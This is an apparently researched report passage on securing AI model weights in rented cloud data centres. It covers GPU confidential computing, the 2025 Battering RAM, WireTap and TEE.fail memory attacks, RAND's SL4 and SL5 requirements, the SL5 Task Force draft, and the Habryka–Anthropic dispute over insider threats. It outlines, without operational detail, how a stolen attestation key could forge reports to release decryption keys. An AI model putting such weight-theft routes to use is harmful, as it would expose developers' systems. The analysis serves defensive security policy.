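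Neither study shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that it does and measure only its overhead. They also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, whereas Yin and Wang, citing an analysis of the chip's design, say that this memory is protected by access controls and isn't encrypted. If the access controls hold, the difference doesn't matter for a remote administrator, but it could matter a lot for someone with laboratory equipment, although a GPU's memory sits in the same package as the processor and is harder to reach than a memory module in a slot.

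#### More than one chip

Large models need several GPUs working together, which gives the provider back some of its influence. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, switches connect eight GPUs, which the provider can divide among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. The provider also runs Fabric Manager, a program that controls where the switches send each group's traffic.

A customer can check its own virtual machine and get a signed report from each GPU, but Yin and Wang found that it can't verify the Fabric Manager program or the routes programmed into the switches. The customer has to trust the provider for both. Encryption on the links should limit what the provider could learn by misrouting traffic, but the Fabric Manager is still provider software at a critical point, and under SL4 a developer shouldn't trust it.

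The biggest models may not fit on one server, and a large training run uses thousands of GPUs across many. Neither team measured confidential computing between servers, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be structurally harder than within one. RAND's conditions also don't clearly cover training, since they describe code that runs a finished model and outputs only its responses. Both studies tested only NVIDIA chips, so their figures can't be applied to TPUs or Trainium.

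Experts still treat confidential computing as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields to rank what would most improve AI security. Using confidential computing to protect weights and other key components came fourth in importance. A tamper-resistant hardware module for weights, which would address the physical weakness more directly, came eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI companies.

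### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing. In each, they placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect programs or whole virtual machines on those companies' processors.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the researchers broke | Equipment cost |
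|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP: they could corrupt protected memory or replay old contents | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX: they captured data from protected memory | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | SGX, TDX and the latest SEV-SNP: they extracted secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports | Under $1,000 |

Teams at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). CyberInsider credits TEE.fail to Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, and reports that the parts for the attack, some secondhand, are easy to buy. Even an OC1 amateur has a $1,000 budget in RAND's classification. The necessary skill and server access are much harder to get.

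In 2024, the KU Leuven group behind Battering RAM disclosed an earlier attack, BadRAM, that needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

TEE.fail matters most for AI servers because it works on DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, and the servers that Yin and Wang tested used DDR5 and relied on TDX. The TEE.fail researchers took attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", according to The Hacker News (2025). They also showed that someone with such a key could run AI workloads without any protection and undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the processor's report.

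In the example of the rented server, the provider already has the encrypted weights. With a stolen attestation key, someone at the provider could forge a report describing a protected machine that doesn't exist. Because the report would have a valid signature and the right fingerprint, the developer's key service would release the decryption key. The thief could then decrypt the weights without having to copy a terabyte from memory.

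The stolen key might even come from a different machine, because the attestation report shows that a genuine chip signed it but not where that chip is. A developer could reduce this risk by listing the chips in its own servers and rejecting all others. The attacker would then have to tamper with one of those servers, which guards and inspections might prevent.

#### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but neither plans to release a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies consider physical attacks outside their threat model. Keysight says the threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks".

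This position is defensible for many customers. A bank may mainly want to keep out other customers, remote hackers and administrators without physical access to the server, and the attacks don't show that confidential computing fails against any of them. The bank can reasonably assume that nobody will open its server and attach a device to the memory.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out when the attacker may be the cloud provider. A provider's technicians open servers every day, and planting a device during a repair would look like routine work. The TEE.fail attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security. That is a serious obstacle for an outside intruder, but a provider already controls the host's operating system.

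On current evidence, confidential computing could stop a host administrator who acts alone, because one employee often won't have access to both the memory slots and the host software. It is much weaker against an administrator and a technician working together, or against a government that orders the whole company to cooperate.

RAND anticipated the problem by requiring protection against physical attacks. In 2024 it identified only GPUs as lacking this protection, but the 2025 attacks showed that the processors used to verify the GPUs lack it too. A developer using these chips still can't meet the requirement, however well it sets up the rest of the system.

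SL4's physical rules may partly make up for this. Guards and digital systems must watch every route to the weights, and no one person or pair may get in without further approval. Nobody may bring a digital device near the machines. These rules would make it difficult to install even a very small device, provided that the guards and approvers don't all work for the provider, whose staff the rules are meant to stop.

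### Whether SL4 still allows a commercial cloud

SL4 requires developers to keep weights in protected setups with a few controlled connections to the outside world. RAND suspects that this is "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", but thinks a "more boutique service" might meet the requirement. It also says that no cloud is secure enough unless the developer's hardware at least has its own room.

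So an ordinary rented server probably doesn't qualify for SL4, even with confidential computing turned on. It is less clear what a boutique provider could do without taking the developer below SL4, because RAND doesn't describe such a service.

#### Signs that a cloud is acceptable

The benchmark includes security controls comparable to FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's general security baselines for cloud services. Parts of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds meet that baseline. Since RAND chose a cloud standard for Level 4, it probably didn't intend the level to exclude every cloud.

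But the requirement does little to specify where the weights should be kept. It applies to the developer's organisation, which must have similar controls but doesn't need the certification. FedRAMP High also doesn't require hardware that hides a customer's data from the provider while a program is using it. A cloud provider could fully meet the baseline and still have administrators who can read a server's memory.

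The words "when available" are a more important concession, because in 2024 they allowed a developer to aim for SL4 without confidential computing. Without it, only the other measures could have kept a cloud provider's staff away from the weights of a model running on the provider's server.

Under RAND's wording, how much excuse developers have in 2026 for not using confidential computing depends on what has to be available. If RAND meant any working product, developers using NVIDIA chips mostly no longer have an excuse. If it meant one that satisfies all three conditions, confidential computing still isn't available and may not be for years, because the chip makers don't plan to fix the physical weakness.

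The first interpretation makes more sense. RAND knew that GPUs had no physical protection but included the measure anyway because the experts thought it so important. A developer that waited for a perfect chip would go without a real defence against remote administrators in the meantime.

#### Signs that it isn't

Any cloud business would find SL4's limits on output difficult to accept. The hardware has to restrict how much data can leave a protected setup, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights, though it says the figure needs more research. At that rate, stealing a full copy through the network would take 20 years.

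For a one-terabyte model, an annual output limit of 5 percent allows 50 gigabytes, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time, and this is enough for roughly 400 a second. Asad and Grunseid got about 5,700 tokens a second from a single server with eight GPUs, running a much smaller model whose own limit would have been nearer 50 tokens a second. Compressing the text would help, but a developer that treated each server as a separate setup would still use only a small part of the server's capacity. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

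The limit covers every continuous connection, whereas SL3 exempted some ways of using the model. On a rented server, it should include the link the provider uses to restart machines and reinstall software. RAND also wants all connections to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and supports little beyond asking the model for a response. A provider could hardly manage a server through such hardware, so it would have to disconnect its usual tools, and the developer would lose much of the convenience it was paying for.

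Under SL4's policy, third parties are also "never allowed access to weights or the protected setup". The equivalent rule at SL3 covered only the weights, and one could read it as a limit on whom the developer gives permission. The SL4 rule also covers the equipment, and a provider's technician who replaces a broken GPU is a third party with access to it.

A cloud provider could still have a role if the protected setup were small enough. RAND allows it to be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. If it is the whole data centre, the provider's staff can't enter, so the provider could do little more than lease out the building. If it is one sealed server, the provider could supply the power, cooling and network around it and remove the whole server when it failed. The developer's staff would then have to open and repair it.

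SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. A developer in a boutique cloud might count the guards, the restricted cables, the specialised connection hardware and confidential computing as its four. But a hostile provider could defeat the first three if it hires the guards, lays the cables and installs the connection hardware. That would leave only confidential computing, on chips that researchers have broken with less than $1,000 of equipment and access to the server. To have four layers that the provider can't remove, the developer would have to put its own people in the building and control most of the hardware around its servers.

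## Level 5: whether a commercial cloud can host the weights at all

In 2024, RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore includes measures that still need development. RAND left out anything that would need novel research, but thought implementing the full list would probably require help from the national security community.

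RAND's experts disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL5 list is therefore a rougher guide than the others, and reading much into its exact wording is risky.

SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, up from four. It also includes everything in SL4, where RAND already doubted that a standard cloud service could qualify. RAND doesn't say whether a cloud provider can still have a role.

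### Three kinds of site

An ordinary cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs for many customers at once. A provider could also run a dedicated site for a single developer, or the developer could run the site itself. Six of the SL5 measures bear most directly on that choice:

| SL5 measure | Ordinary cloud region | Dedicated site run by a provider | Must the developer run the site? |
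|---|---|---|---|
| Completely isolated network | No | Yes, if the provider manages it only from inside | No |
| Supervised access for everyone | No | Yes, but two provider employees could collude | No, though its staff should do some of the supervising |
| No key recovery | Only if the developer keeps the keys elsewhere | Yes, if the provider has no recovery route | No |
| Protection equivalent to that for top secret compartmented information | No | Yes | No |
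| Formal verification of key hardware | Only if the hardware's makers provide it | Only if the hardware's makers provide it | No, and running the site wouldn't help |
| Extremely reliable hardware and software suppliers | Very unlikely | Possibly, if a reliable source vouches for them | No, though it could write more of the software itself |

None of these measures requires the developer to run the site. The stronger reason for the developer to run it is SL4's rule against third parties in the protected setup. If that setup is the whole building, a provider can do little more than lease the building to the developer.

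#### The isolated network

SL5 allows two ways of storing weights. One is a network with no outside connection, where RAND expects developers to do their training and at least some of their research. Several people must approve any data that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. The data must be encrypted and stored on media that are easy to destroy and that each hold less than 1% of the model, or under 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Removing a full copy of that model would take 20 months, even if the reviewers approved every transfer.

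An ordinary cloud region can't work like this, because the provider's engineers and its identity and key services manage the servers over a network. A dedicated site could, and Amazon has run an air-gapped cloud, one with no outside connections, for US intelligence agencies since 2014. According to *SL5 Control Catalog*, the US Defense Department also has a standard, IL6, for cloud providers that handle secret information.

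These clouds show that a provider can run a site cut off from the rest of its business. But their customer is a government, which can investigate the provider's staff, inspect the buildings and prosecute people who leak secrets. An AI developer can rely only on its contract and the checks the provider allows.

Isolation would remove many of the dangers in an ordinary cloud. An intruder with a forged login token, like the ones used in the Storm-0558 attack, would have nothing to connect to, and a host administrator would have to be in the building. The remaining danger would come from the people inside and from the software updates and spare parts the site still needs.

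#### People, keys and buildings

Even authorised staff may not interact with an SL5 system unless another trusted, authorised person is present. RAND doesn't say who should employ either person, so two of the provider's technicians could satisfy the rule and still steal the weights together. The rule also wouldn't help against a government that ordered the provider to cooperate. A developer could reduce both risks by insisting that one person in each pair work for the developer.

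The inspections have the same problem. Someone has to check every device in the isolated network frequently, for example every week, for drilled holes, replaced cables and hidden equipment. If the provider's staff do this, they may be checking their colleagues' work.

A dedicated site would also be a tempting target. The Foundation for American Innovation expects both states and sophisticated insiders to attack data centres for training frontier models, which it describes as having "an unprecedented concentration of value" (*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, 2026).

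The rule against key recovery applies to every key that protects the weights or gives access to them. A cloud provider can usually help a customer who has lost the login to its account, but SL5 would forbid that kind of recovery. A developer could prevent it by keeping the keys in its own system, but losing a key would then make that copy of the weights permanently unusable. Keeping several copies under different keys would reduce the risk of losing the model but give a thief more targets.

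SL5 also puts security ahead of keeping the system running. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a serious fault. This rule is awkward for cloud companies, which compete partly on reliability.

The building is less of an obstacle. The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in specially built rooms or buildings called SCIFs, and SL5 requires equivalent protection for any system that contains the weights or has access to them. A provider could build a site to those specifications. RAND doesn't require the government to accredit it, but advises consulting the relevant agencies for the full requirements.

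#### Hardware proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. SL5 requires this for the hardware components most critical to the weights' security, such as the interface between the protected setup and the outside world. SL4 already requires that interface to be very simple, so verifying it should be much easier than verifying a whole GPU.

The component's maker must supply the proof, or enough of the design for someone else to produce one. This requirement is the same whether the component is in the cloud provider's building or the developer's.

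### Who decides that a supplier is reliable

RAND's summary of the benchmark lists using hardware and software "only developed internally or by an extremely reliable source" as an example of a strong limit on suppliers. The detailed version also allows products that a reliable source recommends but did not make, as long as the source keeps vetting any hardware it recommends. This helps cloud providers, because a trusted body could approve their servers without having built them.

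RAND suggests the national security community as that body, but doesn't say what a developer should do if the community supplies no list of trusted makers, or whether the developer may decide for itself which makers to trust. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, wrote in the 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government should consider creating lists of trusted suppliers. That suggests developers didn't yet have one they could use.

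A government's own use of a cloud is weak evidence that a developer should trust it with model weights. The Defense Department's experience with Microsoft's escorts showed how little a government may know about its provider's staff. Buying a service shows that a government found it acceptable for some purpose, which falls far short of the continuous vetting RAND has in mind.

The developer can't avoid the question by running its own site. It could write much of its own software, but hardly any developer could design and manufacture all its own processors, memory and network equipment, so someone outside the company would still have to vouch for the parts it didn't make.

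### Models that serve customers

A model on a completely isolated network can't answer the public's questions, so RAND's summary requires weights to be on such a network "except for production use". Readers could take that exception as permission to keep a commercial model on ordinary servers.

The detailed benchmark rules that out. It requires every copy of the weights to be on an isolated network or inside a device modelled on a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant equipment that key services use to protect their master keys. RAND expects all production models to use these devices, including models used only by the developer's staff.

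A developer would train the model on the isolated network and load the weights into the device there. The device would be the only storage equipment allowed to carry the weights out. At its new site, it could run the model and allow limited fine-tuning (further training), but it could never output the weights. The hardware would have to enforce these limits, since checking that the device is running approved code wouldn't be enough. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect it from physical attack.

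This is where a commercial provider could be most useful at SL5. If the device worked as intended, the provider could supply power, cooling and a network connection without any of its staff being able to reach the weights. The device still couldn't be housed in an ordinary hall full of other customers' servers, because it must sit inside an SL4 protected setup with its own room and tightly controlled connections.

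RAND considers these devices far more robust than its other measures because they leave less to attack and depend less on people following rules. RAND's example is the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations at the top of the system that lets browsers verify websites. These keys are extremely sensitive but support services that huge numbers of people use.

The comparison with private keys supports the principle better than the engineering. A private key takes up a few kilobytes at most and fits inside one small module, while a frontier model is vastly larger and needs many GPUs that constantly exchange data. RAND didn't know of any existing device of this kind. It left open how the GPUs would synchronise, whether a developer could copy weights from one device to another to meet rising demand, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the model's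 outputs.

One of RAND's specifications also can't be followed literally, because it requires the enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, which has only four levels. RAND adds that the standard may not be sufficient and recommends guidance from national security agencies.

Today's confidential GPUs provide some of the security RAND wants, but they lack the physical protection and hardware-enforced limits it calls for. A developer could therefore keep an unreleased model in an isolated building and work towards SL5, but it would have no compliant way to offer that model to customers.

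Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead an industry effort to reach SL5, raised the same problem in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights. One of the open questions she listed was whether developers could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

### The 2026 standard

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. She wrote it with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a colleague named only as Guy. The Task Force wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to.

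The group began in March 2025 and describes itself as a non-profit effort across the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists data centre operators, chip providers, AI companies and national security officials among the participants. Companies that might have to follow the standard helped to shape it. The people thanked in it include security chiefs at OpenAI and Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing, though the Task Force notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

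*SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls in 10 families, according to its website, which was updated in June. The controls form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds stricter instructions for a particular use. NIST didn't write this overlay and has a separate project to produce its own overlays for AI.

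The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Later versions will build on IL6, the Defense Department's cloud standard. If the draft doesn't mention a protection, the Task Force may not have reached it yet.

#### Networks and buildings

The Task Force requires an air-gapped network with no publicly accessible components. The network may connect several sites through encrypted links, each with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", more isolated parts of the network where only approved and signed code may run. Each enclave must be in a single building, and its outgoing connection must be too slow for anyone to steal a model through it. Larger transfers must use encrypted disks.

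This avoids RAND's production problem by limiting the most sensitive models to internal use by staff. The Task Force expects such models to be most valuable for automating AI research inside the company, which would make it easier to go without customers for them. That would be much harder for a company that depends on selling access to its best model.

Every system that can access protected information must be in a "Red Zone", built to selected parts of the government's SCIF rules. A Red Zone has continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances that let staff check each person before they go further. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out, and the racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding of their own.

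A provider could build all this, but who would approve it is a harder question. The Task Force replaces government accreditation with approval by a chief security officer or a site security manager, and doesn't say that this person must work for the developer. At a site run by a provider, the provider's own manager might therefore approve the building. The Task Force lists the value of such self-certification as an open question.

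#### Staff

Only people with the highest of five private clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone with that clearance must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors, and the organisation must log everything the escorted person does.

The clearance involves a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, interviews with the applicant and their references, and a new check every 13 months. The Task Force acknowledges that private vetting has limits and that developers may need government help.

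Thiergart argued in 2025 that official clearances take too long for the AI industry and that companies can't replace their many foreign engineers. A private clearance system could admit those engineers, but it couldn't use classified intelligence about them.

The escort rule is stricter than Microsoft's arrangement for the Defense Department, but it could fail in the same way, because it requires the escort to have a clearance and doesn't mention technical skill. An escort could watch a technician plant a device and mistake it for a repair. The rule would also take a lot of staff time. Parts fail constantly in a large AI data centre, and every visit by an uncleared technician would occupy one of the developer's most trusted people.

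#### Suppliers and chips

The developer has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously and pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors. It must also inspect critical hardware for tampering, with methods such as X-rays. These rules let the developer judge suppliers without waiting for a government list, but they don't make its judgement as good as an intelligence agency's. The US government has a programme for trusted chip factories, for example, but private companies can use it only for work on a government contract.

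The most important rule for a cloud provider is that each accelerator (a chip that runs AI models) must be able to deny its host machine access to the memory holding sensitive data, even if someone has full control of the host. The chip would block the host's access to that memory before decrypting the data, then encrypt the results before restoring access.

A host administrator would then see only encrypted data. This goes further than confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which depends partly on the host's main processor. The TEE.fail attack exploited that dependence. An accelerator that didn't depend on the processor would avoid this weakness but would need strong physical protection of its own, which the Task Force also requires.

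The Task Force cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor. The Task Force doesn't yet know whether suitable commercial chips will be available in time. Chipmakers have to include these security features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer can't add them to servers it already rents.

A compromised host might still leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. The Task Force suggests that a chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or run them in larger blocks that someone has already checked.

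#### Adversary or trusted party

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* names the most capable states as adversaries and includes insiders and compromised suppliers among its threats, but does not say whether the data centre operator's staff count as either. It does not name the operator itself as an adversary or give it duties as a trusted party. It assigns most duties to "the organization", which usually seems to mean the AI developer.

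The controls treat an operator much more like a possible attacker than a partner. Its technicians need escorts unless they have the highest clearance, its equipment has to pass inspection, and its host machines can't read the data on the accelerators. A developer could still give the operator's employees that clearance, and the draft wouldn't stop them from guarding the site.

The Task Force hasn't decided whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which also affects how much a commercial provider can do. A provider could house several customers' enclaves in one secure site if a shielded rack is enough, but renting from a cloud provider would lose most of its advantages if each enclave needs a separate building. Under the draft, areas with no path to protected information can share a building with a Red Zone, so a provider could at least run those areas.

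NIST places more trust in operators in SP 800-239, its draft publication on AI data centres. The draft divides responsibility among operators, their tenants and model owners, and assigns most of the measures to operators, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). It also lists insider threats and risks between tenants, but it leaves staff, buildings and supply chains to related work, so it doesn't settle whether operators' staff are trustworthy enough for SL5.

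### A government-owned site

Nevo proposed a different way to reach SL5. He argued that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states, and that industry was unlikely to build one without government support. Companies don't bear all the harm that a theft would do to society, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

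His plan would take two to three years of coordinated work across the US government. Agencies would first study whether they could adapt existing sites, then build small pilot facilities that run models but don't carry out their main training. The full-scale data centres would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with private organisations, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

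| | Nevo's proposal | SL5 Task Force's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | The US government | Not specified |
| Who approves suppliers | Possibly the government, through trusted lists | The developer |
| Who vets staff | The developer, using a process government agencies design | The developer, perhaps with government help |
| Who can use the models | Government clients in the pilots; wider use not specified | People and systems on the isolated network |
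| The cloud provider's place | A partner in building the site, perhaps also in running it | Not specified |

Government ownership would help in deciding who is reliable. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about foreign spies and tampered hardware. Nevo also wants these agencies to attack the systems every quarter, partly to test the defences against dishonest employees. A cloud provider could contribute engineering skill without having the final say over the building.

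The drawback is that the developer would depend much more on the government. An American company might accept that, especially if it already works on national security. A foreign developer would no longer face the risk of a US order to its cloud provider, but its weights would be in a building that the US government owns.

Nevo's proposal and the Task Force's draft could also complement each other. Nevo and the Task Force both want the tools for SL5 to be ready before anyone has to use them. A government pilot could test the Task Force's rules on escorts, enclaves and chips before a developer spent billions complying with them.

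### Whether anyone has reached it

Neither the Task Force nor its host institute names a data centre operator that has claimed SL5. In August 2026, the Task Force was still building prototypes of "mock SL5 datacenters" with frontier AI companies, according to a profile of one of its researchers by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

In May 2025, Thiergart's informal impression was that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and fully reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies don't publish enough to check this. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

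If a cloud provider claimed SL5, the claim could cover only part of what the level requires, because RAND defines each level for a whole system, including the developer's staff, software and handling of keys. A provider could show that its site was suitable for an SL5 system, but a developer that kept another copy of the weights on a less secure server would still not meet the level.

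## How developers apply the levels: Anthropic's ASL-3 dispute and other frameworks

Developers have mostly written their own security standards, borrowing selectively from RAND's report. In 2025, Anthropic's standard led to a public argument over whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. RAND's SL3 also leaves this unclear.

The standard was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that the company first published in 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes RAND's report in a list of guidance to follow "where appropriate", but contains no claim that Anthropic meets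 any of RAND's levels.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees" and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. This is close to SL3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders but not the main state operations.

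### The changing rule on insiders

Anthropic has changed its wording on insiders twice since March 2025:

| Version | In effect from | Insiders covered | Insiders left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | "Most insider risk" | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it, and all state-compromised insiders |
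| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | No list | No list |

Anthropic had promised in version 2.1 to resist most insiders, which would naturally include an engineer who sold the weights for money. Version 2.2 no longer covered that engineer if their job gave them access to the relevant systems. Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it describes a person's access, not their skill. An employee with a login to the right server counts as sophisticated even if they have little technical ability. The definitions of "basic" and "sophisticated" also overlap, since someone who could request temporary access but hasn't yet done so fits both.

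Anthropic justified the change by saying its main worry was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets round those safeguards, than through stolen weights. It argued that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk.

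The policy doesn't say whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. Counting a cloud provider's staff as insiders gives a developer more people to defend against under RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders, but it gave Anthropic fewer under ASL-3, which didn't require defending against insiders with access.

### The argument that Anthropic broke its promise

Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, posted in November 2025 on LessWrong, the forum he runs, argued that the company's promise covered its own cloud providers and that the company probably couldn't keep it. He had sent Anthropic a version one or two months earlier, and published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its Claude models.

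The first of his four premises is that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams covers any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He didn't think the exclusion of sophisticated insiders could apply to another company's staff, because everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

The second is that Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to those three companies. Habryka inferred this from the long list of cloud regions where customers can use Claude. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in these buildings or access logs that the provider couldn't alter.

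The third premise is that a senior executive at one of the providers could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the servers. The team might make small changes to the access logs, or redirect a new Claude server to a machine of its choosing.

Finally, he argued that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights fairly easily, for example by copying the server's memory. He cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference as a sign that data centres didn't yet have the necessary protections. That is fairly weak evidence, since a company can publish a design it already uses.

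If all four premises are true, Anthropic was breaking its policy. Habryka didn't consider this especially reckless, and wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic would benefit the world. He mainly wanted to show that the policy was a poor guide to what the company would do, so that people would look for governance that doesn't rely on companies to enforce their own promises.

#### Whether a provider would try it

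Habryka guessed a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft. He gave about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the possible scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which a large company committed fraud despite the enormous consequences of getting caught.

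Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, thought there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers. Hodak pointed out that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send executives to prison.

Hodak is probably right that such a theft is very unlikely, but Anthropic may still have broken its promise, because it defined ASL-3 by kinds of attacker and made no exception for those with little reason to attack. The largest cloud companies also build competing models, which gives them more reason than most to want Claude's weights.

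### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments without exception, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May 14 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

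Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy for the same reason. He found it natural to group together everyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons. In support, he cited a web page from CISA, which also produced the guidance that RAND recommends for SL3.

Karnofsky was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. For models at this level, he thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough and that theft by a cloud provider wouldn't noticeably add to the danger. This is a reasonable argument about which attackers matter, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had put corporate espionage teams on its list.

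Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders under the broad definition. He had expected 50 to 100 from reading the policy. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who has no permission to see the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights and, after asking around, still didn't know why the policy used the other wording.

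He then gave a different defence. His impression was that the attackers ASL-3 covered included partner employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

In his second defence, Karnofsky accepts much of Habryka's first premise. On that view, Anthropic had promised to stop a data centre technician, and the question is whether its security works. Under the written definition, the same technician could count as a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic had no duty to stop. Six months after the exclusion took effect, Anthropic's staff therefore hadn't given one clear account of whom it covered.

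One commenter searched RAND's report to see how the word is used there, but the report couldn't settle the dispute because its definition is unclear on the same point.

#### The defence based on AWS's design

Another commenter objected to the third and fourth premises, citing AWS's Nitro servers and NCC Group's review of them. The commenter argued that standing next to a machine doesn't give anyone access to what is on it, and suggested that any competent cloud provider would have similar controls.

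Habryka replied that hardware has a long history of failing against people with unlimited physical access. He thought even a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights on a typical server running Claude.

The two were partly discussing different attackers. Nitro is designed to stop an administrator acting alone, while Habryka's attackers have an executive's backing and can take a server apart. The claims in NCC Group's review didn't directly cover such attackers. A review of AWS also provides little evidence about servers at Google or Microsoft.

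### What an outsider can check

Only the first premise is mainly about definitions. The others are factual claims, and much of the evidence is inside Anthropic or its providers:

| Premise | What it depends on | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The promise covers espionage teams at the cloud providers | The meaning of Anthropic's exclusions | The wording of the policy |
| Ordinary cloud data centres hold the weights | Where and how the providers run Claude | Which regions offer Claude, but not the precautions at each site |
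| An executive could get a team to the right servers | The provider's internal controls | Almost nothing |
| The team could then extract the weights | The hardware and how Anthropic has set it up | Published attacks on similar hardware, but not the actual setup |

The text fits Habryka's reading of "insider" better. Anthropic attached its footnote defining insiders to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers, and it mentioned only employees when explaining the May change. That explanation also depends on the group being small, which is harder to believe if it includes the staff of three cloud companies.

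A separate rule in the policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This suggests that the standard was supposed to apply in full when a partner hosted the weights, though the rule doesn't specify which of the partner's staff Anthropic had to guard against.

The exclusion for about ten well-resourced groups gives Anthropic a better defence, although its staff didn't use it in the discussion. Habryka argued that the exclusion didn't apply because the theft wouldn't require unknown software flaws, and because many other organisations are as capable as Amazon and Google. But the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, whichever method it uses, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly be three of the ten.

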